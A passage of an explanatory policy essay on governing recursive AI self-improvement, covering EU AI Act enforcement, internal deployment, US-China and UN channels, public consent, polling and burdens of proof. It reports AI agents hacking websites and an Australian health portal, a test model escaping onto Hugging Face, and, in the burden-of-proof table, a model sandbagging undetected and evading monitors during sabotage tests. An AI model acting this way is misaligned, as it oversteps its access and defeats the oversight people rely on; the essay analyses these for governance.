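| Evaluation | When the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Test the model, with independent experts if it chooses |
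| Measures | When "necessary and appropriate" | Tell the company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine | After the company has answered preliminary findings | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission calls talks with companies its "first tool of choice". Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets it demand that a company reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for withdrawing a model from the market, so on a literal reading the Commission could do that without testing the model. A court might still consider that disproportionate.

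Under the draft rules that the law firm CMS describes, the Commission could demand a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and access to the computers that run it in order to evaluate the model. The final rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission could impose a fine of €1.5 billion on a company with €50 billion in turnover, whereas the maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to provide documents or access, or to take a measure it has requested. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, but none of today's leading models are that old.

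Staffing may limit the Commission more than the law does. Its AI Office is adding 38 people to monitor companies. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### The first enforcement cases

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks before its powers took effect (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 31 July). Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

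The European Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The office sent one set of requests to developers of advanced models, asking about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

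By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes.

By early December, the Commission had spent more than three months on information requests in these cases and appears to have announced no evaluation, withdrawal or fine. At that pace, an intelligence explosion could make models obsolete before the Commission finished examining them.

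The cases also test the limits of the AI Act, which exempts research and testing that a developer does before marketing a model or putting it into use. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies escaped test models as the difficult question. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as it did at Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

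The Act gives that interpretation some support because it excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. The companies could reply that they never meant to test anything on Hugging Face. Even if the Commission wins, its argument depends on a model escaping, so it wouldn't apply to a model that stayed inside the company and designed its successor.

### A model used only inside an American company

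The fullest analysis of that case is by Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, which he revised in mid-2026. He considers it "an open question" whether the AI Act covers internal deployment, but thinks the better reading is that it often does:

1. The Act covers a developer that puts an AI system into service in the EU, including for its own use. The definition of an AI system doesn't exclude one that only employees use.
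2. Duties for general-purpose models normally begin when a developer places the model on the market. But if the developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, Recital 97 of the Act treats the model as being on the market.
3. Automated research needs such a system, because a bare model can't edit code or run experiments.
4. The company must still have a link to the EU. Staff in a European office might use the system, or colleagues in California might send them its results to use there.

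The most obvious objection also comes from Recital 97, which exempts a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could claim this exemption for its research agents. The Commission could answer that a system that designs the company's next product is essential to its business.

A second exemption covers systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo thinks it is narrow, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which treats small laboratory experiments more leniently than work on new products. By that standard, a model built to study deception in a controlled setting would be exempt, while one that improved the company's training methods would not. Pistillo concedes that the boundary is blurred. Some pure science is done on a huge scale,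 as at the Large Hadron Collider, and a discovery about how models learn may later become part of a product.

The fourth step leaves the largest gap. If only staff in the United States used the model and its results stayed there, the Act would probably not apply. A developer with offices in Europe could nearly meet these conditions by denying its European employees access to the model, much as it could avoid American export controls by excluding foreign employees.

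The EU could still put pressure on a developer that wants to sell the successor model in Europe, because the developer must assess the model's risks throughout development, including before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's code of practice, which lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must report how they have used a model to develop other models, and they promise to continue development only if the risks are acceptable.

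This gives the Commission a reason to ask about automated research in California, although Chan and colleagues think the code covers such research inadequately. But what the Commission can threaten is the loss of European sales. A company that expected a decisive lead within months might delay its European release and continue the research.

### Britain and China

Google DeepMind, a frontier laboratory, has its headquarters in London, but Britain has no law aimed at frontier AI. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to demand a model, delay one or stop a training run.

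The UK government promised in July 2024 to introduce legislation covering developers of the most powerful AI models. Its September 2026 update on AI still listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive bill and a single regulator.

A British statute could cover internal deployment more directly than the EU's Act, because some of the research happens in Britain. Parliament could require DeepMind to get approval before using a new model to build another in London. Google could then move the work to California, so the law would be most effective if the US adopted a similar one.

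China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023. Companies whose public services could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The rules expressly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover the internal research that could produce an intelligence explosion.

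No binding Chinese rule appears to single out self-improving AI. An official safety framework from 2024 warns that AI might escape human control, but companies treat it as guidance.

Chinese officials can do more than the written rules suggest, however. In November 2020, regulators halted a share sale by the financial company Ant Group, which would have been the world's largest, two days before trading was due to start. A government that can do this could probably halt a training run faster than an American president could, and with less risk of losing in court. The same discretion would leave outsiders with little assurance that a halt would last.

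### The American and Chinese warning channel

Earlier talks between Washington and Beijing on AI had achieved little. At a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Trump's officials showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

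At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. The next exchange was due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The two governments describe the agreement differently. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American account calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and says both leaders adopted that term for AI. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference may be mostly branding, since Trump now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Neither name commits either government to limits on superintelligence as researchers define it.

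In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China should be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected them to compare methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. As of 17 November the talks had not yet happened, and neither government had said who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). No results appear to have been made public by early December, and it is unclear whether the talks took place.

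The channel can work only if each government learns about incidents itself. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. He suggests that the governments would likely use the channel if an AI agent broke into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to use it only for more serious incidents, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

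Under either threshold, a company could automate all its research without setting off an alert, as long as there was no accident. To cover an intelligence explosion, the two governments would have to warn each other about the speed of research as well as about accidents. Each would then tell its main rival how far ahead it was. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may already be close to the most that relations between the two governments allow.

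### What the United Nations can bind

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI, neither of which can impose binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual report that must be relevant to policy but may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments discuss that report and other matters, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies cover only non-military AI.

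The panel could still influence a decision to stop. If it concluded that an intelligence explosion had begun, governments would find it harder to dismiss the evidence as one company's marketing or one country's strategy. But the panel has no right to inspect laboratories, so it would depend on what developers published.

The Security Council has far more power. In September 2026 it heard from Sam Altman and Dario Amodei about the risks of AI. That briefing created no obligations, but the council can create them by resolution. In 2004, for example, it required every country to pass laws against terrorists and other private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could likewise require every country to forbid private developers from attempting full RSI.

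A UN Security Council resolution limiting AI development would need nine of 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, the countries with the leading developers. The council could therefore help those two countries impose a limit they had already agreed on, especially on developers elsewhere, but it couldn't impose one on either country without its consent.

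### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, but their people would share the harm if a developer elsewhere lost control of its systems. This is already happening on a small scale. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australian officials had no part in deciding how OpenAI contained its agents.

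International law gives these countries some basis for complaint, because a state must not knowingly let people use its territory to harm other states. Australia and New Zealand made a similar argument against France in 1973, when radioactive fallout from French nuclear tests was crossing the Pacific. The International Court of Justice told France to avoid tests that caused such fallout while the case continued, but France went on testing. The court dropped the case in 1974, after France announced it would move its tests underground.

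Suing over AI would be harder, because the risk from a training run is disputed, whereas fallout can be measured. The United States also no longer accepts the court's general jurisdiction, so it could probably keep most such cases from being heard. The French case suggests that a lawsuit can add to political pressure, but that a government determined to continue can ignore the court.

Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. In November, three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to support it, according to Uuk. They also want the EU to develop its own ways to check what companies report about their computing power and test results.

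The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which governments set up after the 2008 financial crisis. That board's members agree on standards for banks, but each country has to put them into law. An AI board that worked the same way could give smaller countries common tests and shared evidence, but it could not halt a training run in a country that disagreed.

Smaller countries would have more influence if they set the same conditions for access to their markets. The EU can already deny developers access to its market, and developers that refused the conditions would lose more revenue if other countries joined it. Some countries also control supplies that developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Withholding the machines or chips would slow the growth of computing power over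 months or years, but existing data centres would keep running. The countries involved would also risk retaliation from governments they rely on for trade or defence.

The EU is seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU failed to persuade Trump but hopes the Democrats' victory in Congress will help. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, sees Congress as a possible partner for talks on global rules but expects the talks to be slow.

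## The public's claim to decide

Most people whom an intelligence explosion could harm cannot vote in the United States and own no shares in a frontier developer. They have few legal ways to stop one, but they may still have a moral claim to a say. Where pollsters have asked, mainly in the United States, large majorities want AI to develop more slowly or under stricter control. Public support for a pause is much harder to judge because answers change with the wording of the question.

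### The argument from imposed risk

The moral argument has five steps:

1. An intelligence explosion could do grave and irreversible harm to people everywhere.
2. Almost none of them have agreed to that risk, and they can't avoid it by refusing to use AI.
3. Nobody may expose other people to a serious risk without a justification that those people could reasonably accept.
4. A developer's own belief that the risk is worth taking is not enough, because its executives and investors stand to gain far more than most people.
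5. Developers and governments therefore owe the people at risk a say in whether to go ahead, and on what conditions.

The third step draws on the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, though other considerations can override it. He accepts exposing a person to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This test is stricter than the calculations of Bostrom and Jones, which add up benefits and losses across a whole population. Hansson objects to such sums because they let one person's gain cancel another's loss.

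The fifth step requires an account of who should take part in the decision. Under the affected-interests principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin argues that nobody can know whom a decision will affect until it is made, so the principle has to include everyone the decision might affect. He accepts that this would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. Where that is impractical, he suggests limiting what a smaller group may do to outsiders, or requiring the group to compensate them.

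A worldwide vote sounds less absurd for a technology that might kill everyone than it does for most policies, since no narrower group contains all the people at risk. Nobody could be compensated after human extinction, so if a worldwide vote is impossible, Goodin's reasoning leaves only limits on what developers may do.

The complaint that nobody asked the public dates back to at least 2023, when Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* objected that a handful of chief executives had decided for everyone else that human-level AI should exist. The political theorist Elke Schwarz told Vox that power in the industry was already too concentrated for people even to propose collectively that companies should not pursue human-level AI.

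### Objections and replies

Everyone imposes some risk on others. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and a society that required permission for every risk could not function. Hansson answers that drivers and pedestrians take part in a rough exchange. Most people gain from a system that lets others drive, and elected governments set the speed limits and require insurance. Frontier AI research has no such exchange yet, because research in California puts a farmer in Malawi at risk, while the farmer imposes no comparable risk on Californians.

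Supporters of rapid development can reply that the farmer would gain from cures and growth. That could satisfy Hansson's test if the benefits reached the farmer and the risk were small enough, but developers would have to show both, and citing an average would not be enough.

Unanimous consent is also impossible. One patient's refusal stops only that patient's operation, whereas one person's refusal of an AI project would overrule billions of others. Hansson himself rejects individual vetoes over collective decisions for this reason. But the argument requires only that people have a say, which a fair vote can provide. A majority can still treat a minority unjustly, so a decision this grave might require more than a simple majority.

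A related objection is that stopping also imposes harm. Someone with a disease that AI might cure in five years has not agreed to wait ten. I think this objection succeeds against anyone who treats the lack of consent as a reason to ban AI outright. But it does not refute the fifth step, because the patient has a claim to vote too.

Future people cannot vote, though they have the most at stake. Governments have tried to represent them. A 2015 Welsh law, for example, created a commissioner for future generations, who can advise public bodies and review their decisions but can't veto them. Another approach is to prefer choices that later generations can reverse. That usually favours waiting, since people can build a superintelligence later but can't undo a catastrophe. The case for waiting is weaker if wolajacy is right that a halt might become permanent.

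Perhaps the most practical objection to letting the public decide is that voters know too little about AI to judge, and they do need experts to estimate the chance of losing control. But how much of that risk to accept for longer lives or greater wealth is a question of values, and machine-learning researchers have no special authority over it.

### What Americans tell pollsters

In a poll of Americans by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 8 October 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

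Other pollsters got nearly the same result with different answer options. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 5,119 adults could also answer "not sure"; 16% did, while 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". Pew ran the survey in February, months before the Hugging Face incident. YouGov (2026) found 65% for "too quickly" around 1 June, down from 71% on a similar question three weeks earlier.

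Fear of extinction is harder to measure, and polls have asked about it in different ways. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, asked whether extinction was likely. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a poll by Politico and the research firm Public First that offered several levels of risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured concern. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that asked people to rate the risk.

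| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain, 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico and Public First, 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults | At least a "moderate" risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | National sample of adults | "Very" or "somewhat" concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
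| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, 9 to 13 October | 2,545 adults, with some questions put to half of them | "High risk" of human extinction | 33% |

Three-quarters of Americans worry about human survival, and two-thirds see no high risk of extinction, so a campaigner and an opponent could each truthfully cite public opinion. The figures don't conflict, because people can worry about something they consider unlikely. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. The danger many of them have in mind may therefore have little to do with self-improving AI.

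### How wording changes support for a pause

Polls differ most on what to do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI's development, but very few wanted to stop it completely. In the Quinnipiac poll published 12 days later, nearly a third of respondents chose to stop it. The results probably differ because Quinnipiac attached a condition that made the stop temporary.

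Advocacy groups have found much more support for stopping. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which favours a more cautious path, asked likely voters whether they agreed or disagreed with statements. By contrast, the poll described in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* asked voters to weigh caution against competition with China.

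| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News and YouGov, 16 to 18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Slow down or stop, among other options | Slow down; very few for a complete stop |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | National sample of adults | Four options for US companies | 30% stop "until their safety can be evaluated"; 47% slow down |
| Politico and Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause to reduce the risks, or continue | 48% pause; 31% continue; 22% don't know |
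| Future of Life Institute, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support it |
| AI Policy Institute, 10 and 11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | No smarter-than-human AI until companies "can show it can be controlled" | 82% agree |
| Fox News, 12 to 15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful; 20% rapid |

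Support for some kind of stop therefore ranges from very few people to 82%. The Quinnipiac result suggests that offering a middle option lowers support, because some people who would choose a pause over carrying on would rather slow down. Promising that the stop will end once AI is safe raises support. Agree-or-disagree questions also tend to inflate agreement, because some people say yes to any reasonable-sounding statement, and few would defend building something that nobody can control.

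This pattern predates the present debate. In TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, Daniel Colson, the AI Policy Institute's director, said after a June 2024 poll that people found neither stopping AI nor leaving industry unrestricted acceptable, and wanted "some third way". The 2026 polls fit that description fairly well, suggesting more public support for pacing than for either a ban or no new limits. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents backed independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

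President Trump's main argument, competition with China, has limited public support. Slightly fewer than half of the AP-NORC respondents thought it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, while about eight in ten thought it highly important to keep AI under human control. In September 2023, the AI Policy Institute presented 1,118 Americans with five versions of the argument for beating China, and most respondents rejected each one, Vox reported. Republicans care more about the race than Democrats do.

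### Whom people want to decide

Answers about who should be in charge also depend on the options offered. In the Fox News poll, self-regulation appeared to lead narrowly, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. When the Future of Life Institute included scientists among its options, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies.

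People also want several groups involved. Gallup found that 54% wanted the government to write rules for AI companies and 53% wanted companies to write shared rules, while only 16% would let each company write its own. Respondents agreed more about testing, which 72% wanted independent experts to do.

Polls show distrust of both AI companies and political parties. Three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the ABC News poll, 66% said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, yet 49% trusted neither party to handle it. Someone designing a new regulator could reasonably conclude that the public would accept scientists more readily than politicians. But most respondents have probably never thought about how the scientists would be appointed or who could dismiss them.

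### Opinion outside the United States

Pollsters have asked fewer questions about pausing AI elsewhere, and many of the results are older. A 25-country Pew survey in spring 2025 found that, in the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited, among the highest shares in the survey, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

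British opinion resembles American opinion. In a late 2024 survey of 3,513 people by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. In a January 2025 poll of 2,344 British adults commissioned by the campaign group ControlAI, 60% supported outlawing the development of smarter-than-human AI. The sponsor and the phrase "smarter-than-human" may both have raised that figure.

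In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos interviewed people online, and its Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole. The question was also about products, so the answers don't show what Chinese people think of an intelligence explosion. Still, an American majority for slowing down can't be assumed to represent world opinion, and a global vote might not go the way American campaigners expect.

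### Opinion at the ballot box

An opinion has little effect on elections if people vote on something else. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction but left it out of their top two, and only about one in fourteen of those who expected extinction included it. The others may have felt powerless, or their answer about extinction may have been a passing thought.

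AI seemed to matter more by November, when NBC's exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The 56% doesn't show that AI had overtaken the cost of living or any other issue, because voters could call any number of issues major, whereas Jain allowed only two. NBC also combined AI with data centres, which affect electricity bills now.

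On 3 November, voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, by the count in National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers count up to 45. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of under a thousand people, which rejected mandatory public hearings for large industrial projects. The rules that passed vary a great deal:

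- The most common approach caps electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts.
- Some measures apply only for a limited period, such as 180 days.
- Urbana and Hubbard, two cities in Ohio, banned data centres outright with about three-quarters of the vote.
- One Kansas measure forbids the thirstiest data centres for ten years, and only another public vote can reverse it, The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports.

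The reasons were mostly local. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) quotes Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, who found worries about home electricity bills and the grid in cities, suburbs and farming areas. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) adds pollution and a long-standing demand from Black communities for a say over what companies build near them. Someone who fears superintelligence and someone who wants cheaper power could vote the same way, so the vote counts don't distinguish between them.

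The places that voted were also not a random sample. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, so towns with organised opponents were more likely to vote. The results are good evidence that such opposition can win across party lines. They are weak evidence of national opinion, which the ABC News poll measures better. In that poll, 66% of adults opposed new data centres in the country, and 72% opposed one in their own community.

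Candidates' victories are even harder to interpret. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points, but voters were also judging the president, the economy and both men's records. After the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced AI, a new regulator and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, objects that the local votes were about permits and costs and don't amount to a consensus on frontier models. That seems right, and a member of Congress who wants to claim public support for a law on self-improving AI has better evidence in the polls on safety standards.

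The votes also bear on the consent argument because people who had formal power over one part of the AI industry used it, despite heavy spending by the other side. The campaign group Data Center Resistance estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. This suggests that the side with more money would not automatically win a public vote on AI.

### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

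Polls record what people think before they have heard much about a subject, while citizens' assemblies are meant to show what people would think after learning about it. Organisers choose an assembly's members by lot to match the population in age, sex, education and other respects. The members hear from experts on several sides, discuss the evidence in small groups with trained facilitators, and vote on recommendations. A deliberative poll uses a similar process, but participants answer the same questions before and after so that researchers can measure how their opinions change.

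| Exercise | Who took part | Subject | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| British citizens' juries, 2019 | Two juries of 18 people, for five days each | Whether an AI system should explain its decisions if this makes it less accurate | The data protection regulator used the results in its 2020 guidance |
| Meta's community forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should behave | Advice to Meta, which was free to ignore it |
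| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people, over three weekends | What the European Union should do about AI | Advice to EU leaders; the European Parliament passed the AI Act while the panel was still meeting |

The British juries had the clearest effect, probably because a regulator needed an answer to a narrow question. Jurors were willing to trade explanations for accuracy in medical decisions, such as diagnosing a stroke, but much less willing to do so in recruitment and criminal justice. A single poll question about "explainable AI" would not have revealed that difference.

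None of these three exercises addressed whether companies should let AI build its successors. An assembly on that question could give members options that polls don't clearly separate: reporting, pacing, a conditional pause and a ban. Members could also say how much risk they would accept for earlier cures, and whether their answer would change if China continued. Expert evidence would be the main difficulty, because researchers disagree about almost every important number and whoever picks the speakers could influence the result. Rival camps could each choose some of the speakers and question each other's speakers in front of the members.

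### What "strong public buy-in" could mean

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence made "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting its proposed prohibition but did not define the phrase. There are at least four ways to test for such buy-in, and their results could easily differ.

A poll is the quickest method and could cover many countries. But poll results depend so much on wording that the person who writes the question would have too much power over the outcome. A fairer test would have several independent pollsters ask the same agreed question repeatedly over a year or more, with a middle option and a "don't know". Even then, respondents would know that their answers had no direct effect.

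A vote in a legislature has legal force, and its members can demand evidence and amend the terms. It is also the only one of the four that the United States could use nationally without inventing a new procedure. But voters choose legislators mostly for other reasons, so a majority in Congress could approve an intelligence explosion that most voters opposed. Requiring two-thirds of each chamber would strengthen buy-in, though it would also let a minority keep the prohibition in place.

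A referendum has stopped a technology before. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it has never operated. The United States has no national referendum, but California, where several leading developers are based, lets citizens put laws on its ballot. The Austrian result is also a warning, since hardly anyone would call a one-point margin strong support for either side.

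An assembly gives the most informed answer but speaks directly for very few people, so it is probably best at preparing a decision for others to make. Ireland used one this way for abortion. Ninety-nine citizens began meeting in October 2016 and recommended changing the constitution, parliament debated the recommendation, and 66% of voters approved the change in May 2018. The public could see how the proposal was developed before voting on it.

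The Irish process took about 19 months. In Chan and colleagues' illustration, fully automated research reaches ten times today's pace in about 17 months. A government that wanted to follow the Irish model would have to start well before it needed the answer, and would need some way to hold back the research in the meantime.

All four tests also have a boundary problem. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would leave out 96% of the people at risk. Häggström's demand for a solid majority of humanity would meet Goodin's principle, but no institution could organise the vote. A more realistic version would require approval from legislatures in many countries, including ones without a frontier developer. It would also require separate approval for each AI system, because people who accept one model have not agreed to whatever it builds next.

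## How much proof should be required, and from whom

A company, an agency or the voters will have to decide, before all the evidence is available, whether an AI system may help build its successor. A default rule determines what happens in the meantime. A permissive default lets development proceed unless someone shows that it is too dangerous, while a restrictive default stops it unless the developer shows that it is safe enough.

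American law is mostly permissive, and the FRONTIER Act would keep it that way by requiring the commerce secretary to find an imminent catastrophic risk before suspending a model. The licensing plans from Sanders and Casar, and from Khanna, are restrictive.

### One model under two rules

Suppose a company has trained a new model and is about to use it to help build the next one. The new model's test results resemble those in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

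| Test result | Permissive default | Restrictive default |
|---|---|---|
| In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. | The new model looks safer than the one already in use. | Half of an unknown risk is still an unknown risk. |
| When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on purpose without detection, and sometimes got past monitors during sabotage tasks. | It did this under instruction. Nobody has shown that it would do so unprompted. | The company can't rely on its monitors to catch a model that did so unprompted. |
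| Testers found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking reasoning. | There is no evidence of a hidden channel. | The result is reassuring only if the tests would have found one. |
| Decision | The model starts work on its successor. | The model waits. |

An official could accept every result in the table and still reach either decision. The restrictive default risks holding back a safe model. In this case, that would mean losing some months of faster research, though the company could go on selling its existing products. The permissive default risks letting a dangerous model shape the next one, which might pass a hidden flaw on to every later model. That is a good reason to be stricter about this use than about a small upgrade to a customer-service chatbot.

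Another reason to put the burden on the company is that it holds most of the evidence. An outsider who had to prove danger would first have to get access to it. The main drawback is that nobody can prove there is no risk, so a hostile official could always ask for one more test. A fair rule would therefore state in advance how much evidence is enough.

OpenAI already uses the restrictive default on a small scale. When a monitor raises a serious alert during training, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

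OpenAI also favours this default for full RSI. In a September proposal, it wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the proposed standards would not automatically lead to licensing or compulsory reviews before release. Without such a review, each company would judge for itself whether it could proceed safely.

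### Precaution, cost-benefit analysis and waiting

The precautionary principle supports the restrictive default. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. This version only rejects uncertainty as an excuse for delay, while stronger versions require anyone who wants to do something risky to prove that it is safe.

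The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the strongest objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself, because inaction also carries risks. A pause, for example, might delay cures or let a careless rival take the lead. Sunstein would keep a narrower principle for catastrophes. That principle would still apply to AI, but it wouldn't show which of two possible catastrophes to guard against.

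Cost-benefit analysis deals with this by weighing the risks on both sides. Some of the firmest opponents of superintelligence accept it in principle. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* says risk managers should estimate the total risk to society and halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. But the answer depends mostly on a probability that nobody can measure. In the break-even calculation for a year's delay, for instance, raising the risk from 1% to 10% makes a demanding requirement easy to meet, so a precise-looking result can mainly reflect the analyst's guess.

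A separate argument favours waiting for information when a mistake would be irreversible. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set it out formally in 1974. In an invented example, a project has a 95% chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 10, and a 5% chance of being unsafe and causing a loss of 100. Waiting a year reduces the benefit to 9.

- Going ahead now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.
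- Waiting, and then learning for certain whether the project is safe, is worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, because nobody would launch a project they knew to be dangerous.
- Waiting and learning nothing is worth 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 100 = 3.55.

The project passes a cost-benefit test today, but waiting a year is still better if it yields reliable information. A test developed in that year that never raised false alarms would have to catch only about a fifth of dangerous projects to make waiting worthwhile. The strongest objection to this argument is that waiting would be a loss if nothing were learned during the year.

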